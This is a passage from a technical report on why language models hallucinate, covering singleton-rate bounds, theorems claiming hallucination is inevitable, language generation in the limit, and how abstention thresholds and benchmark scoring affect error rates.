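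This summary leaves out the correction terms, which are small only for large training sets. With 364 wrong dates, the second term lowers the minimum error rate by about half a percentage point. With a billion training examples, the third term lowers it by another half point, so a model with a *δ* of zero will be wrong at least about 19% of the time. With a million examples, the third term is almost 12 points, and the minimum falls below 8%. The 20% is only an illustration, because the paper does not measure the singleton rate of any real training set.

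The main step of the proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A model's output cannot depend on an answer it never saw, so we can imagine that the unseen answers were chosen at random after training. However the classifier has already labeled the possible dates, its expected error rate on these questions is one half. Theorem 1 doubles the classifier's error rate, so the model's error rate is roughly the whole missing mass.

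In this argument, the model makes errors about people whose birthdays it never saw, and the singletons only indicate how many such people there are. A model may well remember every birthday it saw once, and the supplement describes a calibrated program that does. For people it never saw, the program abstains as often as the training source does and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so no lower bound on the error rate in this setting can be much higher.

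The program also shows why adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A calibrated model would say "I don't know" as often as the writers of that text did, but what they didn't know has no particular connection to what the model knows.

### Facts that follow a pattern

For many facts, the singleton bound does not imply that a model must make errors. Training data mentions every country's capital many times, so the singleton rate is zero and the bound falls below zero. For grammar and spelling, a good model makes few classification mistakes, so the minimum error rate given by Theorem 1 is low. Kalai and Vempala call a fact systematic if a rule determines it. For example, a model may never have read that 572 is less than 120,523, but it can work this out from other comparisons. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate on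 systematic facts.

Most ampliative conclusions are less arbitrary than a birthday, but they can't be derived by a rule as an arithmetical comparison can. For example, we can't deduce whose son Johnny is, but the conversation gives good evidence. Kalai and Vempala largely exclude such cases by assuming "regularity", which means that after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Their proof allows some departure from regularity, but the bound weakens as the departure grows. Their example of a departure is people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day. A model can learn these habits and correctly infer a lunch that no one wrote about, so it may hallucinate less than the bound for arbitrary facts suggests.

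*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) shows that under this assumption, a model has almost no chance of saying anything both new and correct, whatever learning method its developers use. Falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, so if all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each has almost no chance of being true. The 2023 theorem is therefore not evidence that inference from patterns fails, because it assumes that no useful patterns exist.

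Uzunoglu and colleagues replace the assumption with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but does not settle. Each has a probability of being true between *α* and *β*. If a model makes these statements, the expected ratio of true ones (discoveries) to false ones (hallucinations) lies between *α*/(1 − *α*) and *β*/(1 − *β*). If each statement has a probability of 0.5, the model makes on average one false statement for every true one, and at 0.9 it makes one for every nine true ones.

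The ratio also depends on which candidates the model states. Suppose half have a 0.9 probability of being true and half have a 0.3 probability. A model that states them all equally often is right 60% of the time, or three times for every two errors. A model with enough discrimination to tell the two groups apart can state only the stronger candidates and be right nine times for every error, but it then omits the true statements in the weaker group. Raising the threshold for the Flemish students involves the same trade-off.

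Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine a different part of the 2023 theory. They ask whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. If regularity holds, it can do so only by never going beyond its training data. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements will mostly produce falsehoods, because most unseen statements are false. If it concentrates on a few instead, it has no basis for picking the true ones. The first point assumes only that truths are rare, but the second assumes regularity, so a model with evidence about which unseen statements are true can escape the argument by concentrating on those.

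Das and Srivastava also point out that the 2023 framework has no semantic notion of truth. It counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training text can produce it, and as a hallucination otherwise. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct statement that does not occur in Wikipedia is a hallucination. A sound new conclusion would therefore be an error even if it were certain. This definition does little harm for birthdays, where a date that no source gives is probably wrong, but it is unsuitable for judging inference.

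A model can fail to learn a pattern even when one exists. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so the model can't distinguish them, and if they are equally common it gets at least half of the completions wrong. A newer example is counting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly found one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to R1 being a better model for the task.

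Invented references are harder to explain. Authors and publishers mention books and articles on many web pages, so few references should be singletons. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect models to invent them, yet fabricated citations are among the best-known and most troublesome hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, which is plausible but is not something the singleton rate measures.

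The theory also explains little about errors in summaries of a supplied document. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must add unsupported statements to a summary, because a program could check each statement against the source and remove the unsupported ones. This is easy when the source plainly contains or contradicts a statement, but checkers disagree about whether to remove reasonable inferences, as with "their son".

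### Experiments with rare facts

Kalai and colleagues cite one experimental test of the singleton bound. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied how often facts appeared in training data and measured how often the resulting models invented new ones. In the first experiment, each fact was a list of six items about a film, such as an actor, the title and the director. The experiment used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before. As the rate of monofacts (another name for singletons) rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

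The bound does not require a steeper rise, because it subtracts miscalibration, which increased along with the monofact rate. When Miao and Kearns tried to treat the bound as an exact equation, the coefficients changed with the model and the data. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

In their second experiment, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on 10,000 invented biographies. Models hallucinated less when the training data had fewer monofacts. They then deliberately miscalibrated T5-Small, the smallest of the four, by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times towards the end of training. The model became more likely to generate facts it had learned well, and its hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level, while the accuracy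 of a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, but early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the facts were deliberately arbitrary. The paper lists Kalai and Vempala as reviewers, so it is a less independent check than it might appear. The paper also does not test whether repetition harms inference. Miao and Kearns warn that it might, since a model that relies on memorised examples could become worse at learning the rules behind arithmetic or letter counting.

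Uzunoglu and colleagues provide some evidence on that question. They trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. The test materials first appeared in a public database after the models' knowledge cut-offs. Between training sets, they varied the share of examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, from 0% to 100%. The higher this share, the more of the new materials the models found. The same happened in a second task, proposing changes to DNA sequences.

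Uzunoglu and colleagues showed that more singletons also led to more wrong proposals from gpt-oss-20b on materials from the same period as the training data. A developer who removes or dilutes rare examples to reduce fabrication may therefore also lose correct conjectures. Discoveries still increased with the singleton share when the number of different element combinations stayed fixed, so greater variety in the training data does not explain the increase.

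When gpt-oss-20b was trained on the reasoning examples for three or five passes, its calibration worsened as the singleton share rose, and more singletons no longer led to more discoveries. At high singleton shares, a single pass gave the best results.

The experiment has two limits. A singleton here was a combination of elements, and chemistry links one combination to another, whereas knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. The scoring also accepted only the recorded formula, so some proposals scored as wrong may have been workable materials. The counts are therefore not a reliable measure of how many errors accompany each discovery.

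### Whether the result survives later training

The theorems hold for any model, but they guarantee errors only if *δ* is small. Pretrained models often appear well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports tests of models from four families on four sets of questions. When models with only pretraining answered directly, the probability they gave an answer, counting all its wordings together, nearly always matched how often such answers were right. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Training on instructions or letting a model reason before it answered could break the match.

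Later training also harmed calibration in other studies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six pretrained models with their instruction-trained versions. Instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, but it also raised calibration error by 13.1%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the harm partly to developers generally measuring accuracy but not calibration. These studies measure confidence in answers to questions, which is related to *δ* but different from it.

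Kalai and Vempala thought that reducing hallucinations might mean accepting this loss of calibration. Kalai and colleagues likewise expect a model that no longer hallucinates to be poorly calibrated in their sense. But a poorly calibrated model can still hallucinate. Suppose that, after further training, the model in the birthday example always answers "3 July" for a person born in October. Only 3 July is now above the cut-off, so *δ* is 1 and Theorem 1 gives a minimum error rate of zero, even though the model is wrong every time.

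According to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning with a simple reward for right answers worsened calibration and increased hallucination in earlier experiments. Miao and Kearns's repetition also worsened calibration, but it reduced hallucination because it moved probability towards facts the model had seen. Worse calibration can therefore increase or reduce hallucination, depending on which statements gain probability.

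Later training can therefore reduce errors below the pretraining bound, but only by teaching the model something pretraining did not. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on whether a model's statements are true could reduce hallucination while still letting the model say new things. A model can also learn to abstain, which is why OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after later training largely because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

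## What the inevitability theorems prove

Although a model can abstain, several researchers have published proofs that hallucination is inevitable or impossible to control. Most of the dispute about these results is over definitions, because the definition of "hallucination" differs in nearly every proof.

### A truth that every model gets wrong

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that answers every question, and the truth as a function *f* that gives each question exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training on examples of *f*, it answers at least one question differently from *f*.

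The proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose three models answer three questions, and every answer is a number.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 3 | 7 |
| Model B | 5 | **2** | 7 |
| Model C | 5 | 3 | **6** |
| Truth | 5 | 3 | 7 |

We get the last row by adding one to each number on the diagonal. The true answer to question 1 is one more than model A's answer, the true answer to question 2 is one more than model B's, and so on. Each model now gets two questions right and one wrong.

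The same construction works for an infinite list of models, because there are also infinitely many questions. Each stage of a model's training gets its own row, so more training only moves the model to another row. The list has to be computably enumerable, meaning that a program can produce it. According to Xu and colleagues, one such list contains all existing language models, because the number of steps each model takes to answer grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

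The truth function is computable, because a program can answer question *n* by running the model in row *n* and adding one to its answer. This program answers every question correctly, which no model on the list does.

A second theorem shows that the true answers can be chosen so that every model is wrong infinitely often. The true answer to question *n* must now differ from the answers to that question in all of the first *n* rows. In the table, the true answers could be 5, 4 and 8. Model A would then be wrong on all three questions and model B on the last two. A third theorem applies the argument to any single computable model. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations, for example by checking its answers.

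This has few consequences for ordinary facts. We chose the truth in the table after seeing the models' answers, but the capital of France does not depend on what any model answers. The theorems guarantee that for any list of models, there is some possible truth that they all get wrong, but not that the facts people ask about are like that. In *Scientific American*'s *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, the three researchers said that every model will hallucinate about some part of the real world because it cannot learn that part. This is correct for some hard calculations, such as their example of listing every string of length *n* in a two-letter alphabet. There are more than a billion such strings for *n* = 30, and no existing model could finish the list for large enough *n*.

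Another example from Xu and colleagues matters more for the remedies. No program can decide in every case whether one statement of first-order logic entails another, so a system that may state only what its evidence entails can't always determine whether a given statement is allowed. But neither example resembles inventing a birthday. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not explain hallucinations on problems that a model has the computing power to solve.

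Banerjee and colleagues also argued in 2024 that hallucination is inevitable. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, summarises their argument that a model can't verify all its responses because its training data is always incomplete. Banerjee and colleagues also connect detecting hallucinations with the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will eventually stop, which no program can do in every case.

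Because the halting problem is undecidable, a model that must answer yes or no to every question of the form "Does this program stop?" will be wrong about some programs. A model allowed to answer "I can't tell" could avoid those errors, and many cases are easy, such as a program that prints one word and ends. Undecidability rules out a method that works for all inputs, but checking a ten-sentence summary against a report doesn't require such a method.

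### Errors that are inevitable but rare

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument and prove a stronger form of it, in which a single ground truth makes every possible model hallucinate. Their definition allows a question to have several acceptable answers and counts any other answer as a hallucination. They then ask how likely a user is to encounter a hallucination.

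An infinite set of questions can have a very small probability. Suppose half of the questions people ask are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long, and so on. A model that got every question of more than 20 words wrong and all others right would fail on infinitely many possible questions, but on fewer than one in a million of the questions people ask.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can bring the probability of hallucination below any chosen level, whatever the correct answers are and whatever people tend to ask. The proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question in the training data with its answer and returns an empty string for any other question. With enough data, the stored questions include nearly everything anyone is likely to ask.

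The amount of data is enormous, because 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no learning method can avoid this exponential growth without assumptions about language. They do not recommend using the program. They argue that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not a limit of computability. This succeeds as a reply to the diagonal argument.

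But it offers no way to keep inference, because Rote Memorizer never infers. The lower bound on data also explains why inference is fallible. If any answer could go with any question, seen examples would reveal nothing about unseen ones. A learner needs assumptions to go beyond its examples, like the one about parents behind "their son", and those assumptions are sometimes false.

### The open-world argument

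Suzuki and colleagues assume that training questions and users' questions come from the same distribution. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that an intelligent system can't rely on this assumption because it will meet unforeseen tasks and situations, and no finite experience guarantees that a pattern will continue. For example, Bertrand Russell's turkey expects food every morning because it has always been fed, but one day it is slaughtered instead.

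Bowen Xu distinguishes two types of hallucination. In Type I, a model contradicts something in its training data, and developers can in principle correct this. In Type II, it generalises wrongly to a case the data did not cover, and this is inevitable under the open-world assumption. Xu treats outdated knowledge as a separate kind of error.

This argument applies the philosophical problem of induction to language models, without adding a new theorem or giving an error rate. If the turkey expects food on 301 mornings and is wrong only on the last, it is right 99.7% of the time. On the last morning, "I will probably be fed today" was still a valid inference in this report's sense, because the evidence made it probable. A Type II hallucination can therefore be a well-founded conclusion that happens to be false. The argument shows that any reasoner that goes beyond its evidence in an unpredictable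 world risks error, but people have always accepted that risk.

Bowen Xu also objects to the diagonal argument. Real inputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them and a model can't make infinitely many errors. A system could also avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know".

But always answering that way outside the training data would mean giving up generalisation. In Bowen Xu's example, a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should be able to answer "What is 1 × 2?" This counts against pure lookup, but the answer follows by deduction, so a system restricted to entailed statements could give it too. The turkey's expectation is a better example of what an entailment rule would exclude.

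### Four properties that can conflict

Karpowicz asks whether a model can combine the knowledge in its parts without distortion, even if it learned everything correctly. The paper models inference as an auction in which components of the network compete to influence the answer. Ideally, the process would have four properties:

- Truthful reporting: components report what they know.
- Conservation: the answer carries no more confidence than the components supplied.
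- Participation: every component with relevant knowledge contributes.
- Optimality: the answer is the best one the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz proves that no method of combination can have all four properties when the components compete to assert a fact that they all hold. Without that competition, the properties don't conflict. The proof relies on the Green–Laffont theorem from economics, which implies that a mechanism that gets truthful reports and picks the best outcome can't also balance its internal accounts under this kind of competition.

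In a second version, which rests on Jensen's inequality, the components assign probabilities to the next word, and the conflict arises when they assign different probabilities to the word that actually comes next. Suppose two components give that word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the penalty for a forecast *p* is −ln *p*. The penalties are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. If the model averages the two forecasts to 0.7, the penalty is 0.357. Karpowicz treats this difference in penalty as confidence that the components did not supply, and it is zero when their probabilities match.

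In a third version, for the transformer, the usual architecture of language models, the surplus is always positive under the accounting Karpowicz chooses. But its size changes if an analyst divides the network into components differently, even though the model's output stays the same.

"Hallucination" in this theory means excess confidence relative to such an account. Karpowicz states that the theorem does not show that the answer is false. In the example above, averaging the forecasts is good practice.

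Karpowicz illustrates the conflict with a model that has information about a negotiation between two countries, including that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but not about the outcome. If a user asks about the outcome and the model invents an agreement that cuts tariffs by 15%, it fabricates. If it answers only that it has no information about the outcome, it withholds the information it has. If it claims to be unsure about everything, it denies that information.

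The remaining option is to reply, "The countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but I don't know the outcome." This reply is truthful and uses all the available knowledge. Karpowicz's only complaint is that users may find it less satisfying than a decisive but invented answer. That is a problem if developers train models on users' ratings, but it does not make fabrication necessary.

Karpowicz also proves that any reasoning that makes a non-negligible amount of new content accessible must violate strict conservation. Karpowicz therefore considers conservation the wrong target for safety and proposes checking whether an answer stays within what some external evidence entails. Under stated conditions, a program can do this check. The check certifies that the evidence supports an answer, not that the answer is true, and it would reject "their son". Karpowicz leaves it to people to decide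 how far beyond the evidence an answer may go.

### Learning to produce correct strings

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the closest formal counterpart to the conflict between preventing fabrication and permitting inference. In its model, a language is any infinite set of strings. A learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the true one, and a string is correct if it belongs to the true language. An opponent reveals correct strings one at a time, in any order, and eventually reveals every one. After each string, the learner must produce a correct string it has not yet seen, and it gets no feedback on whether it was right. The learner succeeds if it makes no more errors after some point.

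Suppose the strings are integers, and the true language is either all integers or all integers from some starting point upwards. The opponent reveals 4, −1 and 6. Every candidate language that contains these numbers also contains everything from −1 upwards, so 0, 5 and 7 must be in the true language. Only some of these candidates contain −2, so it may not be. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define the closure of the examples as the set of strings that all the remaining candidates share. The closure corresponds to entailment, since its members must be correct if the examples are.

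The learner can produce only safe numbers, or it can try to cover the whole language.

| What the learner may produce | Truth: −1 upwards | Truth: −10 upwards | Truth: all whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 upwards | No errors, nothing missing | No errors, nine numbers missing | No errors, infinitely many missing |
| All whole numbers | Infinitely many possible errors, nothing missing | Infinitely many possible errors, nothing missing | No errors, nothing missing |

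More examples help the safe learner if the true set has a smallest number. If that number is −10, the learner covers the whole set once it sees −10. If the true set is all the integers, the learner still never errs, but it always misses infinitely many numbers.

A cleverer learner also fails. Suppose a learner eventually covers exactly the true language, whichever it is. The opponent first reveals numbers as if the true language were "−1 upwards", until the learner covers exactly that range. It then reveals −2 and continues until the learner covers exactly "−2 upwards", then reveals −3, and so on. Continued forever, this reveals every whole number, so the true language is "all whole numbers". But the learner keeps returning to a range with a lowest number, so it never settles on the true language.

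Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove this for a large class of lists. They call a learner consistent if, as its training data grows, the probability that it can produce anything outside the true language falls to zero. It has breadth if the probability that it can produce every unseen correct string rises to one. A list is identifiable if some learner can always work out the true language from correct examples. If a list is not identifiable, no model that writes one word or word fragment at a time can achieve both consistency and breadth on it. E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that most interesting lists are not identifiable.

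The proof is by contradiction. A learner with both properties could produce every correct string and no incorrect ones. If a model writes piece by piece, a program can determine whether the model could ever produce a given string. That program could therefore tell correct strings from incorrect ones and use this to identify the language, which is impossible.

Kalavasis and colleagues show that a model whose range eventually stops changing can't be consistent on these lists, even if it may omit any finite number of correct strings. They also report that *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) gives a list on which no generator of any kind achieves both consistency and breadth.

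### When the safe strings run out

In the example with a starting point, the safe learner always had something to produce, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan also describe a case in which it doesn't. Each language consists of an infinite, evenly spaced sequence of numbers plus a finite number of arbitrary strays. However many examples the learner sees, all of them could be strays, so no unseen number is safe. A learner restricted to entailed strings could therefore never produce anything new.

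But the learner can succeed by taking the two largest numbers it has seen and continuing their spacing. Suppose the true language is 10, 20, 30 and so on, plus the strays 3 and 8.

| Numbers revealed so far | Learner's next number | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 8 | 13 | Wrong |
| 3, 8, 10 | 12 | Wrong |
| 3, 8, 10, 20 | 30 | Right |
| 3, 8, 10, 20, 50 | 80 | Right |

From the third step on, the two largest numbers are multiples of 10, so the learner is always right. A much larger stray, such as 1,003, would cause more errors, but only finitely many.

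This is ampliative inference, because the evidence never entails any of the learner's conclusions. The learner can never tell whether it has made its last error, because another stray could always appear. It draws endless correct conclusions and a few wrong ones, whereas the entailment rule would allow no conclusions.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every countable list, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some method succeeds. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes their algorithm. The algorithm keeps a chain of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and produces strings from the last one it has reached. The true language eventually joins the chain permanently, and every later candidate lies inside it, so from then on the output is always correct. But the later candidates may cover only a small part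 of the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

A correct string corresponds to a true statement, and the closure of the examples corresponds to what the evidence entails. Correct strings outside the closure correspond to true conclusions that a strict rule would exclude. In both cases, a learner with only correct examples can't always tell which conclusions go too far.

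A model with full breadth can produce every true statement, including the birthdays of people it has never read about. Valid inference requires only the conclusions that the evidence makes probable, so the impossibility of full breadth doesn't show that a model must give up any valid inference.

The theory also leaves out probability. It treats each candidate language as either possible or ruled out, so a conclusion with a 96% chance of being true is as unsafe as one with a 4% chance. The learner can't say "probably" or "I don't know" either. Both omissions matter because valid inference depends on degrees of support and confidence.

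A real model has to answer the user's question, whereas a learner in the basic setting can output any correct string. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of a model that only ever outputs "I am a language model" and so never hallucinates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to prompts, but their basic theorem guarantees correct output, not useful output. The theorem also gives no error rate for a real training set, unlike Kalai and Vempala's singleton bound.

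### Feedback and partial breadth

The trade-off depends on the learner seeing only correct strings. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the learner also sees incorrect strings, labelled as such, it can achieve both consistency and breadth for every countable list. In the example with a starting point, the learner can assume that the truth is all whole numbers until it sees a number labelled incorrect. From then on, it covers every number from the lowest correct one it has seen upward. If the true starting point is −10, it will eventually see −11 labelled incorrect and −10 labelled correct, and its range will be exactly right. If the truth is all whole numbers, no number is ever labelled incorrect, so the learner keeps its initial assumption, which is correct.

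Hallucination detection follows the same pattern. In Karpowicz's summary, the main result of *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) is that a detector trained only on correct examples can't, in general, detect hallucinations, but one also trained on errors labelled by experts can.

Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback after pretraining. The result is encouraging, but the theorem assumes an unlimited supply of accurate labels. Human raters can't label a claim about a private person's birthday if they don't know the date, and they may disagree about whether "their son" is an error.

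Other researchers require the learner to produce only a fraction of the true language, rather than full breadth. They call this fraction density and measure it over an unending run, with the strings taken in a fixed order. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes an algorithm by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei that achieves a density of at least one half for every countable list of languages and makes only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee a higher density, because the learner may not repeat examples and the opponent can reveal half of the strings before the learner reaches them.

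This result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the theorem concerns what a model can produce at a given stage of training, while density counts everything the learner ever produces. The result shows that a learner can avoid errors in the long run without being confined to a vanishingly small part of the language.

Panigrahi and colleagues also ask whether it helps to let a learner keep making errors forever at a limited rate. This makes the task possible for some uncountable lists, which are too large to number, even if the error rate falls to zero. For other lists it doesn't help. In one case, a learner that makes finitely many errors can cover only a share of zero, and no rate of hallucination raises that share.

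*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) adds the requirement that breadth be timely, which makes consistent generation with breadth impossible again. A learner can achieve timely breadth if it is allowed occasional hallucinations, which it can make sparse but can't eliminate.

### A system that only looks things up

OpenAI's program answers the questions it can with a database and a calculator and abstains from all others, so it never hallucinates. It is a counterexample to some claims that hallucination is inevitable, but a weaker version of each of those claims still holds.

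| Result | What the lookup system refutes | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument | Every model must state falsehoods | No model answers every computable question correctly |
| Undecidability | Every model must state falsehoods | No program can decide whether every program stops |
| Open-world argument | Every system must generalise wrongly | A system that goes beyond its experience risks error |
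| Karpowicz's theorem | Nothing, since it does not predict false answers | Some answers can't have all four properties |
| Consistency and breadth | Nothing, since the system lacks breadth | On many lists, correct examples alone can't give both |

By the formal definition of Xu and colleagues, even the lookup system hallucinates, because "I don't know" differs from the single correct answer. Yet in their discussion they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong in some possible world. The calculator answers such questions whenever it adds two new numbers, and it would be wrong in a world where *f* gave different sums, but its users don't live in that world.

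The claim that the system never hallucinates also assumes that its database stays correct. Bowen Xu gives the example of someone who has learned that the capital of China is Chang'an, which was once true. He classifies this as outdated knowledge, but a user who relies on a database with the same error still gets a false answer.

The system gains reliability by giving up coverage. If it stored only 4, −1 and 6 from the earlier example, it would cover three correct numbers out of infinitely many. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) describes memorising the training examples as one trivial extreme, with no hallucination and no breadth. The opposite extreme is to produce every possible string, which gives complete breadth and no protection against hallucination.

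Practical systems fall between these extremes. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions. The database contains correct answers to 600. For another 300, the stored facts support an answer that is 90% likely to be right, and for the last 100 there is no useful evidence.

| System | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up stored answers only | 600 | 0 | 400 |
| Also gives the probable answers | 870 | 30 | 100 |

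Lookup avoids 30 errors but loses 270 correct answers, a utility cost of 31%.

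## Declining to answer when unsure: how many correct answers are lost

The lookup system declines every question it can't answer with certainty. A less strict system would decline only when the chance of error exceeds a threshold that depends on how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift.

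### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*L*. If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Below that threshold, the model does better to abstain.

We can apply the rule to the lookup example, which has 600 stored answers, 300 answers that are 90% likely to be right, and 100 questions with no useful evidence. The last column of the table assumes that all guesses on those 100 questions are wrong.

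| Cost of an error (*L*) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Score of lookup only | Score with probable answers | Score with probable answers and guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 600 | 870 | 870 |
| 1 | 50% | 600 | 840 | 740 |
| 3 | 75% | 600 | 780 | 480 |
| 9 | 90% | 600 | 600 | −300 |

At *L* = 9, the threshold equals the chance that a probable answer is right, so it makes no difference whether the system gives those answers. When *L* is above 9, the system should withhold them. A rule that permits only entailed statements is the extreme case, and it is the best policy for every question only if no number of right answers can make up for one wrong one. Someone might accept that condition for questions about drug doses, but it is hard to justify for a question about whose son Johnny is.

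### Why most tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer. This sets *L* to zero, so the threshold is also zero and any guess is worth making. Guessing a random date for Adam Kalai's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response on a test with right-or-wrong marking, because under any probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, at least one answer has some chance of being right.

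"Why Language Models Hallucinate" checked ten influential tests from four leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, marks replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an admission of ignorance may get a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some hallucinations gets a 5 or 6.

Tests of two OpenAI models show how this can mislead a developer. Kalai and colleagues ran both models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with a prompt that didn't mention the scoring and then with one that told them to guess when unsure.

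| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini is more accurate when the instruction is added, so its lower accuracy without it came from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

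The two GPT-5-mini rows also give a rough measure of how many right answers the model lost by abstaining. It lost 5.8 percentage points of right answers, a utility cost of 27%, and avoided 55.9 points of wrong ones. Only about 9% of the answers it withheld would have been right. Abstaining was therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

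### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" tests, which include the marking scheme in each question. For example, the scheme can be that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, or that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. Under either scheme, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

To see how such a test would affect developers' choices, they tried a simple way of reducing hallucination on four leading models of late 2025. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first; if not, it says "I don't know". The table shows the results when the questions did not mention the scoring. The figures for wrong answers and losses in utility are calculated from the published scores, which have two decimal places.

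| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Utility cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 8% |

The method lowers accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, falls from 0.71 to 0.61. With a penalty of 1 for each error, however, the method raises every model's score, and Gemini's goes from 0.43 to 0.52. About a third of the Gemini answers it removed were correct, so removing them raises the score whenever the threshold is above a third.

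When the question stated how answers would be scored, the method improved the scores of all four models at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55 at a penalty of 1 and from 0.71 to 0.73 at zero. At zero, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers, so that gain did not come from abstaining. Abstaining still loses some correct answers when the penalty is stated, but stating it lets a developer adopt a cautious method without lowering scores on tests that don't penalize wrong answers.

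Without the two-answer check, the four models nearly always abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

The check also misses errors that stay the same from one attempt to the next, because if a model has learned something false and repeats it, both answers agree. Users rarely say how much an error would matter to them, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so outside a test a model usually has to judge the stakes from the request.

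### Calibration and discrimination

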